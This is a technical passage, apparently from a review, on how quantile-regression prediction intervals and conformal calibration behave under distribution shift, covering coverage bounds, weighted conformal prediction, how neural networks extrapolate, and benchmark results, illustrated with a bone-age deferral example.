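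This argument applies to every signal that depends only on inputs, including the density ratio. It does not apply when the inputs change as well. A hospital might adopt a new reading standard and a new X-ray machine in the same month, and the new images might produce wider intervals. The alarm would then be useful, but it would be a response to the machine and would not measure the change in standard. The argument also does not rule out detection from outcomes.

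### Widths where the source has no data

The pinball loss does not constrain the width where the source has no data, because training minimizes an average over source inputs. If ℓ(x) is the expected loss of the two bounds at input x, that average, with unlimited data, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[\ell(X)].$$

Two networks can therefore have exactly the same loss and any two widths in a region to which P gives no probability.

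Suppose the source contains only children aged two or over, and a network takes age in years, s, as one of its inputs. We add a hidden unit that outputs max(0, 2 − s) and connect it to the upper bound with weight a. The unit outputs zero for every source child, so a has no effect on their intervals. For a newborn it outputs 2, which moves the upper bound by 2a months. If the newborn's interval was 20 months wide, a = 40 makes it 100 months wide and a = −9 makes it 2 months wide. With a threshold of 30 months, the system defers the newborn when a = 40 and answers when a = −9.

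Neither training on the pinball loss nor conformal calibration can distinguish between the two networks. The unit outputs zero on all the training data, so the gradient of the pinball loss with respect to a is also zero, and a keeps its random starting value unless another term, such as a penalty on large weights, changes it. Both networks give the same calibration scores and so the same margin.

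Lawal and colleagues point out that a source calibration set carries no information about errors in regions where it has no data, so no method that learns only from source data can guarantee coverage there.

None of this proves that trained networks fail to widen their intervals on unfamiliar inputs. The architecture and training procedure together make some networks with equal loss more likely than others, and experiments are needed to find out how those networks extrapolate. An engineer can also add an assumption, such as that each bound changes by at most 3 months per year of age. The newborn's width must then be within 12 months of the width at age two. This limits the width but does not ensure that it is large. Alternatively, the engineer could add a training term that rewards wide intervals on artificial inputs outside the source range, but the warning would then come from that added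 term.

Where the source has even a little data, the loss pushes the interval's width towards matching the spread of outcomes, regardless of how rare the input is.

### A bound on the loss of coverage

If the target distribution is close enough to the source, coverage cannot fall far. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on this loss that holds under any departure from exchangeability, including conditional shift and gradual drift. In their method, the user assigns each calibration case i a fixed weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 before looking at the data.

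Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new case and case i swapped. R turns a sequence of cases into the list of their conformal scores. Then

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde v_i\, d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde v_i=\frac{v_i}{1+\sum_j v_j}.$$

The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. Setting all the weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary conformal calibration. Because the distances involve only the scores, a change in the inputs that does not affect the scores does not weaken the guarantee.

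For independent cases, each swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. If the share of under-fours in the earlier example rises from 10% to 15%, d is 0.05 and the bound guarantees at least 80.25% coverage. Actual coverage is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 87.5%.

A simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee when all calibration cases come from one source. Whether an interval contains the outcome is a single event, so its probability can differ between source and target by at most d, which guarantees at least 85% coverage. When the share rises to 80%, d is 0.7. This argument then guarantees only 20% coverage and the swap bound falls below zero, while actual coverage is 55%.

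The swap bound is more useful when data drift gradually. If each step back adds at most ε to the distance from the new case, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. After an abrupt change k cases ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that limit is about 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the loss but leaves less calibration data, and if all the weights are zero, the interval is infinite.

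Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction around a linear model covered 85.2% of outcomes, against a target of 90%, and weights with ρ = 0.99 raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so drift explains the shortfall. In the original order, coverage dropped in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

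The bound does not show whether coverage will rise or fall. Coverage falls if outcomes become noisier over time and rises if they become less noisy, and nobody can know in advance which will happen without further assumptions. A hospital also cannot compute the distances from unlabelled images, because the distances depend on outcomes. Barber and colleagues leave open whether any procedure could determine from the data whether coverage is likely to hold.

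### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal calibration can correct for the shift when more is known about it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes that only the input distribution changes, that every input possible under the target is also possible under the source, and that the user knows the density ratio w(x).

Picture n calibration cases and one new case shuffled into a single pile. Under exchangeability, each case in the pile is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the cases with high density ratios are more likely. If case i is the new one, the probability density of the whole pile is the target density at case i times the source density at all the others. This equals the source density at every case multiplied by w(xᵢ). The distribution of outcomes given inputs is the same in source and target, so it cancels.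 The probability that case i is the new one is therefore

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

Given the pile, the new score equals the score of case i with probability pᵢ. Take the 90% quantile of the scores with these probabilities as weights. The new score is at or below it with probability at least 90%, and averaging over all possible piles gives the guarantee. The actual new score is unknown, so the method puts its weight at infinity, which can only raise the quantile. For CQR, the margin at a new input x is the smallest t for which

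$$\sum_{i:\,E_i\le t} w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)\Big),$$

where Eᵢ is the CQR score of calibration case i. If all the ratios are 1, this is the ordinary CQR margin.

The ten calibration scores from the earlier CQR example, which run from −9 to 5 months, also show the effect of weighting. With an 80% target, the ordinary margin is the ninth score, 3 months. If the last three scores (1, 3 and 5 months) belong to children under four, who make up 30% of the source and 72% of the target, the density ratio is 2.4 for those children and 0.4 for the others. The calibration weights add up to 10. For a new child under four, the cumulative weight must reach 0.8 × (10 + 2.4) = 9.92, which happens only at the last score. The margin rises to 5 months because the network's larger errors on young children now count for more.

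### Infinite intervals

If the new input's weight is too large, no finite margin is enough. Rearranging the inequality shows that the margin is finite only when

$$w(x)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i).$$

In the example the limit is 2.5, so children under four, whose cases have a weight of 2.4, only just get a finite interval. With a 90% target the limit would be 1.1, and they would all get infinite intervals. With 1,000 calibration cases and an average weight of 1, the limit for a 90% target is 111.

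An infinite interval amounts to abstention, so a deferral system can treat it as a flag. The flag comes from the density ratio, not from the width of the network's own interval. Finite margins can also grow with w(x), so weighting adds information about unfamiliar inputs that ordinary CQR lacks. In a region without source data, the density ratio has no finite value and the theorem no longer applies. If the rule is applied there with ever larger weights, the interval still becomes infinite, which Lawal and colleagues describe as the correct behaviour.

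Users rarely know the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input is from the target, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to the density ratio, and the constant of proportionality cancels in the weights. The method needs no outcomes from the new hospital, but it needs a sample of its images, so it can't protect the hospital's first patients.

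A test of the weighted method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables, and resampled them to create a covariate shift. Ordinary conformal intervals around a linear model covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, against a 90% target. The weighted method covered 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with ratios estimated by either of two classifiers. The conditions were favourable, because there were few inputs and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form for the artificial shift.

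The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit keeps the calculation numerically stable, but in a deferral system it could suppress the flag for the most unfamiliar inputs.

Weighting does not protect against conditional shift. When the old and new inputs overlap, a classifier gives ordinary, finite ratios, and the method produces finite intervals whose guarantee no longer holds. Lawal and colleagues consider conditional shift harder to detect than extrapolation for that reason. Weighting by estimated ratios can also do slight harm when no shift has occurred, because random errors in the ratios remove the exact guarantee, which the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues preserve.

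### The price of a known shift

Two studies from 2026 calculate how much calibration data a covariate shift uses up when the user knows the density ratio. Isaev and colleagues analyse weighted CQR after training and calibration are complete. Their bound on the error in conditional coverage, averaged over target inputs, contains a term for errors in the fitted quantiles and a calibration term whose main part is proportional to

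$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]}{n}}.$$

In the example where the share of under-fours rises from 10% to 80%, the average squared ratio is 0.9 × 0.22² + 0.1 × 8² ≈ 6.4, so 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 155.

Isaev and colleagues also show that this rate is the best possible in a simple constructed problem. All target cases have the same input, and most source cases have another input that provides no information about it. A calibration method can learn only from the source cases at the target input, and their average number is n divided by the average squared ratio. The upper and lower limits on the error shrink at the same rate, but at a 90% coverage target the upper limit is almost 50 times the lower, so the theory gives the rate much more precisely than the error's size.

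If the target has K equally likely inputs and each needs its own margin, the calibration data must be divided again among them. With K = 23 and the same average squared ratio, 1,000 calibration cases leave about seven for each input, fewer than the nine that a finite 90% margin requires.

A shift also makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about one percentage point without a shift. Under the shift towards under-fours, Pournaderi's large-sample formula gives about 2.4 points if the scores are unrelated to the density ratio, and 2.7 if all the misses fall among the under-fours.

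A high density ratio can matter less when the group is rare. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, a density ratio of 21. Dividing the size of the calibration set by 21 would be far too pessimistic, because the subgroup is smaller than the 5% of cases that a 95% interval may miss. The relevant number is 5.2, the average ratio over the 5% of the target where the ratio is highest.

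The method raises the quantile level to guarantee the target coverage for most calibration sets, not only on average. In this example, with 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, Pournaderi's formula raises it from 95% to about 99%. With 500 cases, the required level exceeds 100%, so the method returns the whole range of possible outcomes for every input. A hospital would then have to refer all its patients or collect more calibration data.

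These results assume that the density ratio is known and has an upper limit. Pournaderi also shows that when the ratio is estimated, the extra loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the ratio over source inputs, after rescaling the estimate to average 1. If a classifier's ratios imply that 60% of the clinic's patients are under four when the true share is 80%, coverage can be up to 20 percentage points lower than calculated. Only errors related to the scores reduce coverage, but their size cannot be measured from calibration data and estimated ratios alone.

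The other assumption that matters in practice is that the quantile estimates are accurate. For one class of sparse neural networks, Isaev and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks slowly with more training data when there are many inputs. With ten inputs and quantiles that have two well-behaved derivatives, halving the main part of the bound takes about 128 times as much data, or slightly more with logarithmic factors included. They leave open how best to divide the effort between learning the quantiles and calibrating them.

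They also show that, as training and calibration data grow, the lengths of the weighted intervals approach those of the true quantile intervals, on average over the target distribution. Under these assumptions, the interval widths of a better-trained network therefore depend less on whether an input was common or rare in its training data.

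## How trained networks behave away from their data

Where the source distribution has no data, networks with equal pinball loss can give any interval width. The width there depends on which network training produces, and experiments have found two common patterns. Deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar cases, which would usually widen a prediction interval. The outputs of small networks with a few numerical inputs tend to continue in a straight line, which can widen the interval, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

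### Drift towards the best constant

The strongest evidence that width will rise comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that outputs move towards a fixed value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is often close to the best constant prediction, the single output that minimizes average training loss. With squared loss, that is the average outcome.

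Kang and colleagues trained image and text networks on eight datasets. The shifts included blurred or noisy images, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from other countries. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell training inputs from new ones and taking its average confidence, which runs from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the best constant. The trend held for all three losses they tried: cross-entropy for classification, squared loss, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a mean and a standard deviation.

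The Gaussian networks most resemble a quantile network, because their predicted standard deviation determines the width of an interval. The predicted variance increased as Kang and colleagues rotated images of digits and everyday objects or added noise to them. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, which would have reduced the variance.

The best constant has a large variance because it must account for all the differences between cases:

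$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)]+\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]).$$

The total variation in the outcome is the average noise plus the variation that a good model explains from the input. A network that stops using the input adds that explained variation to its predicted uncertainty.

There is less evidence for regression than for classification. Only two of the eight datasets have numerical outcomes, and only one of those, a set of skin images, has a natural shift. The results are also averages over whole datasets, but deferral depends on the network's response to each input.

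### Why features shrink

A network turns its input into internal features, layer by layer. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features in the later layers. Each layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal weakens over successive layers. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms, called biases.

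Kang and colleagues zeroed the features at one of the last layers to see what those constants produce on their own. The output was close to the best constant prediction for both cross-entropy and squared loss. They observed the same shrinkage in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and in small networks with and without normalization layers.

Their theory covers a much simpler case, a deep network that sorts inputs into two classes and has no biases before its last layer. Gradient descent with very small steps produces weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to one direction, especially in deep and wide networks. If an input's features have little component along that direction in any layer, the network's output is small. The theory does not cover regression or the pinball loss.

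Two experiments found exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digit images to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. The other experiment used a Gaussian network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, moved them away. The network predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A faulty detector might similarly leave patterns in a hand X-ray that raise a bone-age network's estimate. An unfamiliar input can therefore still strongly activate features that the network learned for another purpose.

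### Using the drift to abstain

Kang and colleagues also built an image classifier that could abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. The network predicted the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, a guess made without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is less than the 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains when the network's predictions have fully reverted to the best constants.

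On four image datasets, this reward-predicting system abstained more often as the shift grew. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones, even though it had not trained on any. A third system, whose abstention threshold used data from the shifted images, did better still.

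The ordinary classifier's best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data, which never leads it to abstain. Drift toward the best constant is therefore useful for deferral only if that constant itself triggers deferral. For a quantile network, the interval between the two best constants must be wider than the deferral threshold.

### The best constants for a quantile network

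Suppose that a quantile network has to give the same bound c for every input. Averaging Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's derivative of the pinball loss over all training inputs gives

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_q(Y,c)]=P(Y\le c)-q.$$

A constant prediction is the same for every input, so the best constant for quantile q is the q-quantile of all training outcomes. A 90% interval would revert to the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those outcomes.

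For a bone-age model, if 5% of the training children have a bone age below 4 years and 5% have one above 16 years, the reverted interval is 144 months wide, far above a deferral threshold of 30 months. If both bounds of a 20-month interval drift the same fraction of the way to the 144-month one, the width passes 30 months when that fraction reaches only about 8%.

Shrinking features do not guarantee this result. Let h(x) be the features in the last hidden layer, with biases b and weights w for the lower and upper outputs. The width is

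$$U(x)-L(x)=(b_U-b_L)+(w_U-w_L)\cdot h(x).$$

As h(x) shrinks to zero, the width approaches b_U − b_L. This equals the overall range only if training has placed the two biases near the overall quantiles. Kang and colleagues did not test the pinball loss, and no published work appears to test whether quantile networks revert in this way.

### A wide interval that misses and a narrow one that is right

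Suppose that outcomes follow

$$y=10x+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At any training input, the correct 90% interval runs from 10x − 1.6 to 10x + 1.6 and is 3.3 wide. Over all training inputs together, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome are 0.2 and 9.8, a range of 9.6.

Suppose the deferral threshold is 5. At x = 2, one network reverts fully to the best constants, and another continues the straight lines it learned. How well their intervals do depends on real outcomes beyond x = 1, where the average might keep rising to 20 or level off at 10.

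| Network | Interval at x = 2 | Width | Decision | Coverage if the average is 20 | Coverage if the average is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting | 0.2 to 9.8 | 9.6 | Defer | Almost 0% | 43% |
| Straight line | 18.4 to 21.6 | 3.3 | Answer | 90% | Almost 0% |

If the line continues to x = 2, the reverting network gives a wide interval that misses the outcome, while the straight-line network gives a narrow interval that contains it. The straight-line network would therefore do better on a coverage test, but the reverting network would do better on a test of whether width flags unfamiliar inputs. If outcomes level off instead, the straight-line network gives a narrow interval that misses. The training data are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which network is safer to use at x = 2.

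The example also shows why the biases matter. Suppose the network's only feature is x itself. The exact bounds then have biases of −1.6 and 1.6, so the width would stay at 3.3 even if the feature shrank to zero in the way Kang and colleagues describe.

### When reversion gives no warning

A network that has fully reverted gives every input the same interval, so reversion can narrow the interval for a case that would otherwise have had a wide one. Suppose the average outcome is the same for every input, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 5 for the rest. The correct 90% intervals are 3.3 and 16.4 wide, while the 90% interval for all outcomes together is 12.8 wide. For an unfamiliar input that resembles the noisy cases, the interval would narrow from 16.4 to 12.8 as the network reverted. A system that deferred whenever the width exceeded 15 would defer all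 the noisy familiar cases and answer every case on which the network had fully reverted.

A small group of very noisy cases can make the interval a quantile network reverts to narrower than its average interval on familiar inputs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 95% of inputs and 20 for the other 5%. The correct 90% intervals then average 6.4 wide, but the overall 90% range is only 3.8 wide because most of the extreme outcomes fall outside it. A Gaussian network would revert to an interval about 15 wide, since extreme outcomes greatly increase the variance. The rising variance that Kang and colleagues observed therefore does not guarantee that a quantile interval would widen.

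Reversion also gives little warning when the inputs explain little of the outcome. If y = x + ε in the earlier example, the overall range is 3.4 wide, only slightly wider than the correct interval of 3.3 at each input.

An engineer can check before deployment whether full reversion would trigger deferral by comparing the width of the 5th-to-95th percentile range of the training outcomes with the deferral threshold. If conformal calibration has added a margin to every interval, the engineer should add it to this range too. If the range is narrower than the threshold, full reversion would never trigger deferral. If it is wider, full reversion would trigger deferral, but the network might not revert.

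### Continuing in a straight line

Networks with a few numerical inputs often behave differently. Many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is a patchwork of flat pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what happens beyond the training data. For a point at distance t from the origin in direction v, they proved that a further step of length h changes the output by an amount that approaches a fixed slope times h:

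$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v h \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem applies to very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss, but in experiments the pattern held across different depths, widths and learning rates. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

Xu and colleagues did not prove their result for the pinball loss. However, any ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so both bounds of a quantile network must eventually become straight lines along any direction, whichever loss it was trained with. If s_L and s_U are the slopes of the two bounds and W₀ is the width where the straight section begins, the width at a further distance r is

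$$W(r)=W_0+(s_U-s_L)\,r.$$

The prediction interval widens if its upper and lower bounds diverge, keeps its width if they are parallel, and narrows if they converge.

The bounds can converge even when the network has learned the training data perfectly. In the example with y = 10x + ε, suppose the standard deviation of the noise falls linearly from 2 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The correct bounds are then the straight lines 10x ± 1.645(2 − x), and the interval narrows from 6.6 at x = 0 to 3.3 at x = 1. If the network continues these lines beyond the training data, they meet at x = 2, where the interval has zero width. If the standard deviation of the real noise stays at 1 beyond the training data, the interval there contains almost no outcomes, yet it would pass any width threshold. Beyond x = 2 the bounds cross, and if the software sorts them, the interval widens again.

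Extrapolating in a straight line can also give correct predictions. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network trained on enough data learns a linear relation everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one constant, the errors outside the training data became much larger. Hospital data often have such gaps, since some combinations of age, diagnosis and equipment never occur.

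*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) adds an exception, in which the output of a very wide network follows a quadratic curve near the origin when all the training data are far from it. Engineers usually center inputs on the training mean, so this is less common, but it could happen if the data form separate clusters with a gap around the mean.

### Evidence from median networks

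*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) provides more direct evidence about the pinball loss. It reports results for networks trained to estimate the median in four simulated problems with one input, using absolute loss, which is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5. Over 20 repetitions with new data and new starting weights, the networks' predictions agreed closely inside the training range but varied widely outside it. This shows that the pinball loss does not reliably make small networks revert to a common constant. The experiment does not measure how interval width changes, because the networks estimated only the median.

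The tests on real data covered 590 combinations of variables and training ranges, with every test input outside the training range. On average over 18 network and training settings, the median network's squared error was more than 30% above the best method's in 64% of the combinations. Choosing the setting by cross-validation on the training data reduced this share to 22%. Predictions outside the training range therefore depended heavily on choices such as the number of layers and the length of training.

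Tree-based quantile models usually give constant predictions outside their training data, because they treat a distant input like the nearest training cases. Their intervals therefore keep the width they had at the edge of the data, which may differ from the overall range. This affects how to interpret the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which builds its CQR intervals from trees and tests a quantile network separately.

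### Which pattern to expect

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two patterns in *Exactness at Inference*. They expect outputs to grow without limit in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization layers, and to drift towards a constant in networks with many inputs or an architecture that limits the size of the features. The number of inputs probably matters more than normalization, because Kang and colleagues found similar feature shrinkage without normalization.

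The activation function also affects how a network behaves outside its training range. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks to predict x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued with the slope it had reached at the edge. The output of a network with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in language models, also grew without limit in both directions, although a single GELU unit's output does so in only one. At x = 200, the GELU network predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

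The third network used sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper and a lower limit. Its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The best constant prediction would be about 3 for evenly spaced training inputs, so the network did not revert to it. In a quantile network with sigmoid units, the two bounds would also level off, but at values that depend on the final weights, so the interval could be wide or narrow.

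Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible middle value than an absurdly large one. This is a serious problem for a model that outputs only one number. If a quantile network reverts to the overall quantiles, its interval usually widens as its prediction moves towards the middle, so the width can serve as a warning even when the prediction looks plausible.

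For a deep network that reads hand X-rays, Kang and colleagues' experiments are the more relevant evidence, and they suggest wider intervals away from the training data. For a model that predicts growth from age, height and hormone levels, it is safer to expect predictions to continue in a straight line. No direct test of quantile widths has settled either case.

### Setting the width by initialization

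Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *PI3NN*, report that existing interval methods, including simultaneous quantile regression (SQR), can give "unreasonably narrow" intervals on unfamiliar inputs. Their own method, PI3NN, trains three networks with squared loss. The first predicts the average outcome, and a constant shift turns this into an estimate m(x) of the median. The second, u(x), predicts how far outcomes above the median exceed it, and the third, l(x), predicts how far outcomes below it fall short. The interval is

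$$[\,m(x)-\beta\,l(x),\;\; m(x)+\alpha\,u(x)\,].$$

For a 90% interval, the software sets α and β so that 5% of the training outcomes lie beyond each bound. The width is αu(x) + βl(x), so it is large on unfamiliar inputs if u and l are large there.

To make intervals widen away from the data, Liu and colleagues first train u and l normally and record their average outputs. They then retrain from scratch, initializing each network's final-layer bias to ten times its average output. If the average excess above the median is 6 months, u starts near 60 months for every input. Training lowers it to about 6 months on the source data but does not directly constrain its values elsewhere. In a one-input example, the intervals grew wider with distance from the data, while ordinary initialization left them narrow.

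Training can also reduce the bias, which would lower the width everywhere. The method works only if most of the reduction in width comes from hidden units that act mainly near the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough linear pieces outside the data region and that training does not guarantee this.

The method was tested on a function with ten inputs, whose averages all shifted from 0 to 2. The confidence score is the average interval width in training divided by the width of the new interval, capped at 1, so a lower score means a wider interval. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.28 with the high starting bias, but only from 0.92 to 0.80 without it. SQR's score rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

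SQR's narrow intervals correctly described the noise, which was the same for all inputs, but they did not indicate that the average outcome had moved from 0 to 14. Full reversion would have widened the correct interval from 3.3 to about 5 and produced a score near 0.65, so SQR shows no sign of reversion here. The network had one hidden layer and ten inputs, which makes it very different from the deep image networks that Kang and colleagues studied.

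In another test, Liu and colleagues trained on flights from the smallest US airports and predicted arrival delays at airports of all sizes. Larger airports have longer taxi times and longer flights.

| Airports | PI3NN, high starting bias | PI3NN, ordinary start | SQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hubs | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Medium hubs | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Small hubs | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Smallest airports, as in training | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

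The SQR intervals barely responded to the change of airport. With the high starting bias, PI3NN's intervals at large hubs were roughly four times as wide as the training average. These scores measure only how the width changed, not whether the predictions at large hubs were poor. After training on two years of river flow, PI3NN also gave wide intervals for the unusually wet year that followed, while the intervals from SQR and the other methods stayed narrow.

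The two versions of PI3NN had the same architecture, loss and training data, so their different interval widths on unfamiliar inputs came from the starting biases, which an engineer had chosen. A high starting bias may not work as well for other interval methods. PIVEN, which trains both bounds with a loss favouring narrow intervals, started with biases of 2 and −2 in the flight test, but its score fell only from 0.99 at the smallest airports to 0.83 at large hubs.

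The multiplier of ten is an assumption about how strongly the system should react to unfamiliar inputs. An engineer can use source data to check whether PI3NN still has the right coverage on familiar cases, but would need cases from outside the training distribution to tell whether five, ten or twenty is the right multiplier for a new airport or hospital.

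## Benchmark tests of coverage and width under shift

Two benchmarks have tested quantile networks on data that differ from their training data, one from 2023 using images and one from October 2026 using tables of engineering measurements. In both, coverage is near its target or a few points below it on data like the training data, and far below it under strong shifts. There is much less evidence on whether the intervals widen as coverage falls.

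### Image regression

Gustafsson and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on 12 datasets where the task is to predict one number from each image. Two output branches estimated the 5% and 95% quantiles. A conformal margin adjusted the intervals so that they contained exactly 90% of the outcomes in a validation set from the source distribution. This calibration step makes the method conformalized quantile regression (CQR), although the appendix lists the results under quantile regression. Each result below is an average over five trained networks.

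| Quantity to predict | Difference between source and target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a synthetic microscope image | None | 90.5% |
| | Trained on 50 to 150 cells, tested on 1 to 200 | 52.2% |
| | Trained on under 50 and over 150, tested on 1 to 200 | 64.5% |
| Angle of a computer-drawn chair | None | 90.6% |
| | Trained on 15° to 75°, tested on 0° to 90° | 66.1% |
| | Trained without 30° to 60°, tested on 0° to 90° | 69.6% |
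| Brain tumour area in a scan | Other patients, chosen at random | 87.9% |
| Wealth of a region from satellite images | Other African countries | 82.4% |
| Building area in aerial photographs | Two US cities, then rural Austria | 76.3% |
| Skin lesion area | Austrian images, then Australian ones | 72.0% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Contracted hearts, then relaxed ones | 71.1% |
| Area of cell nuclei in stained tissue | Other hospitals and staining methods | 68.4% |

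The figures for the synthetic datasets understate the failure because many test images still resemble the training images. Suppose the cell counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, and coverage stays at 90% between 50 and 150, where the images are familiar. Those images then contribute 45 of the 52.2 percentage points of coverage, so only about 14% of the intervals for the other half contain the true count. The same calculation gives about 39% for networks trained without the middle counts. For the chairs, it gives 18% beyond the ends of the training range and 29% in the gap. Coverage therefore seems to fall less in a gap than beyond the ends of the training range, although the five networks trained without the middle cell counts differed widely.

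Raising the coverage target helped little. Gustafsson and colleagues also trained networks for 80% and 95% intervals, which covered 49% and 57% of the test outcomes when the training images had only 50 to 150 cells.

Intervals that vary in width sometimes covered more outcomes than intervals of constant width and sometimes fewer. For heart volumes, the quantile network covered 71% of outcomes and a constant margin around a single prediction covered 60%. For cell nuclei, the constant margin covered 84% and the quantile network 68%. The constant intervals were only about 9% wider on the validation images, so average width there is unlikely to explain the gap. An ensemble of five networks with Gaussian outputs had even wider validation intervals but covered 55%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this result. The quantile network may have narrowed its intervals on the new hospital's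 images, or its predictions may have moved further from the truth. Interval widths on those images would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark measured width only on validation data.

### Three levels of shift in engineering data

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods for making 95% intervals on seven public datasets. They split each dataset into source and target data by a variable whose values might fall outside the training data when an engineer uses the model.

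| Dataset | Outcome | Source under hard shift | Target under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older |
| Buildings | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yachts | Hull resistance | Lower relative speeds | Higher relative speeds |
| Naval turbine | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
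| Aircraft engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | That fault and a second type |
| Air sensor | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five rows involve extrapolation, since source and target do not overlap on the chosen variable. In the last two rows, most target inputs resemble source inputs, but their relation to the outcome changes.

Every method also faced two easier tests. One was a random split of the source data, with no shift. For the other, a mild shift, Lawal and colleagues assigned each row of most datasets to the source at random with probability

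$$P(\text{source}\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5\,z(v)}},$$

where v is the shift variable and z(v) is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A row one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of being in the source, and one equally far below has an 82% chance. The target therefore contains mostly high values, but both sets span the whole range. For the aircraft engines, the mild version put a random fifth of the engines from the second dataset into the source.

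The quantile network had two hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 ReLU units each and output the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles, which were sorted to prevent crossing. Lawal and colleagues trained it with the pinball loss on at most 3,000 rows and repeated everything with five random seeds. They did not conformally calibrate its intervals, so its results reflect the pinball loss alone.

They did calibrate several other methods, and split the aircraft data by engine. In a separate check, they drew the calibration rows at random from all the training rows, so the same engines supplied both the training and calibration data. Coverage on new engines then fell from 96% to 90% for a constant margin and from 95% to 93% for CQR, without any shift in the type of fault. The model's errors were smaller on engines it had already seen, which made the margins too small. The same problem could arise at a hospital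 that has several radiographs of each child and splits them by image rather than by child.

### Results for the quantile network

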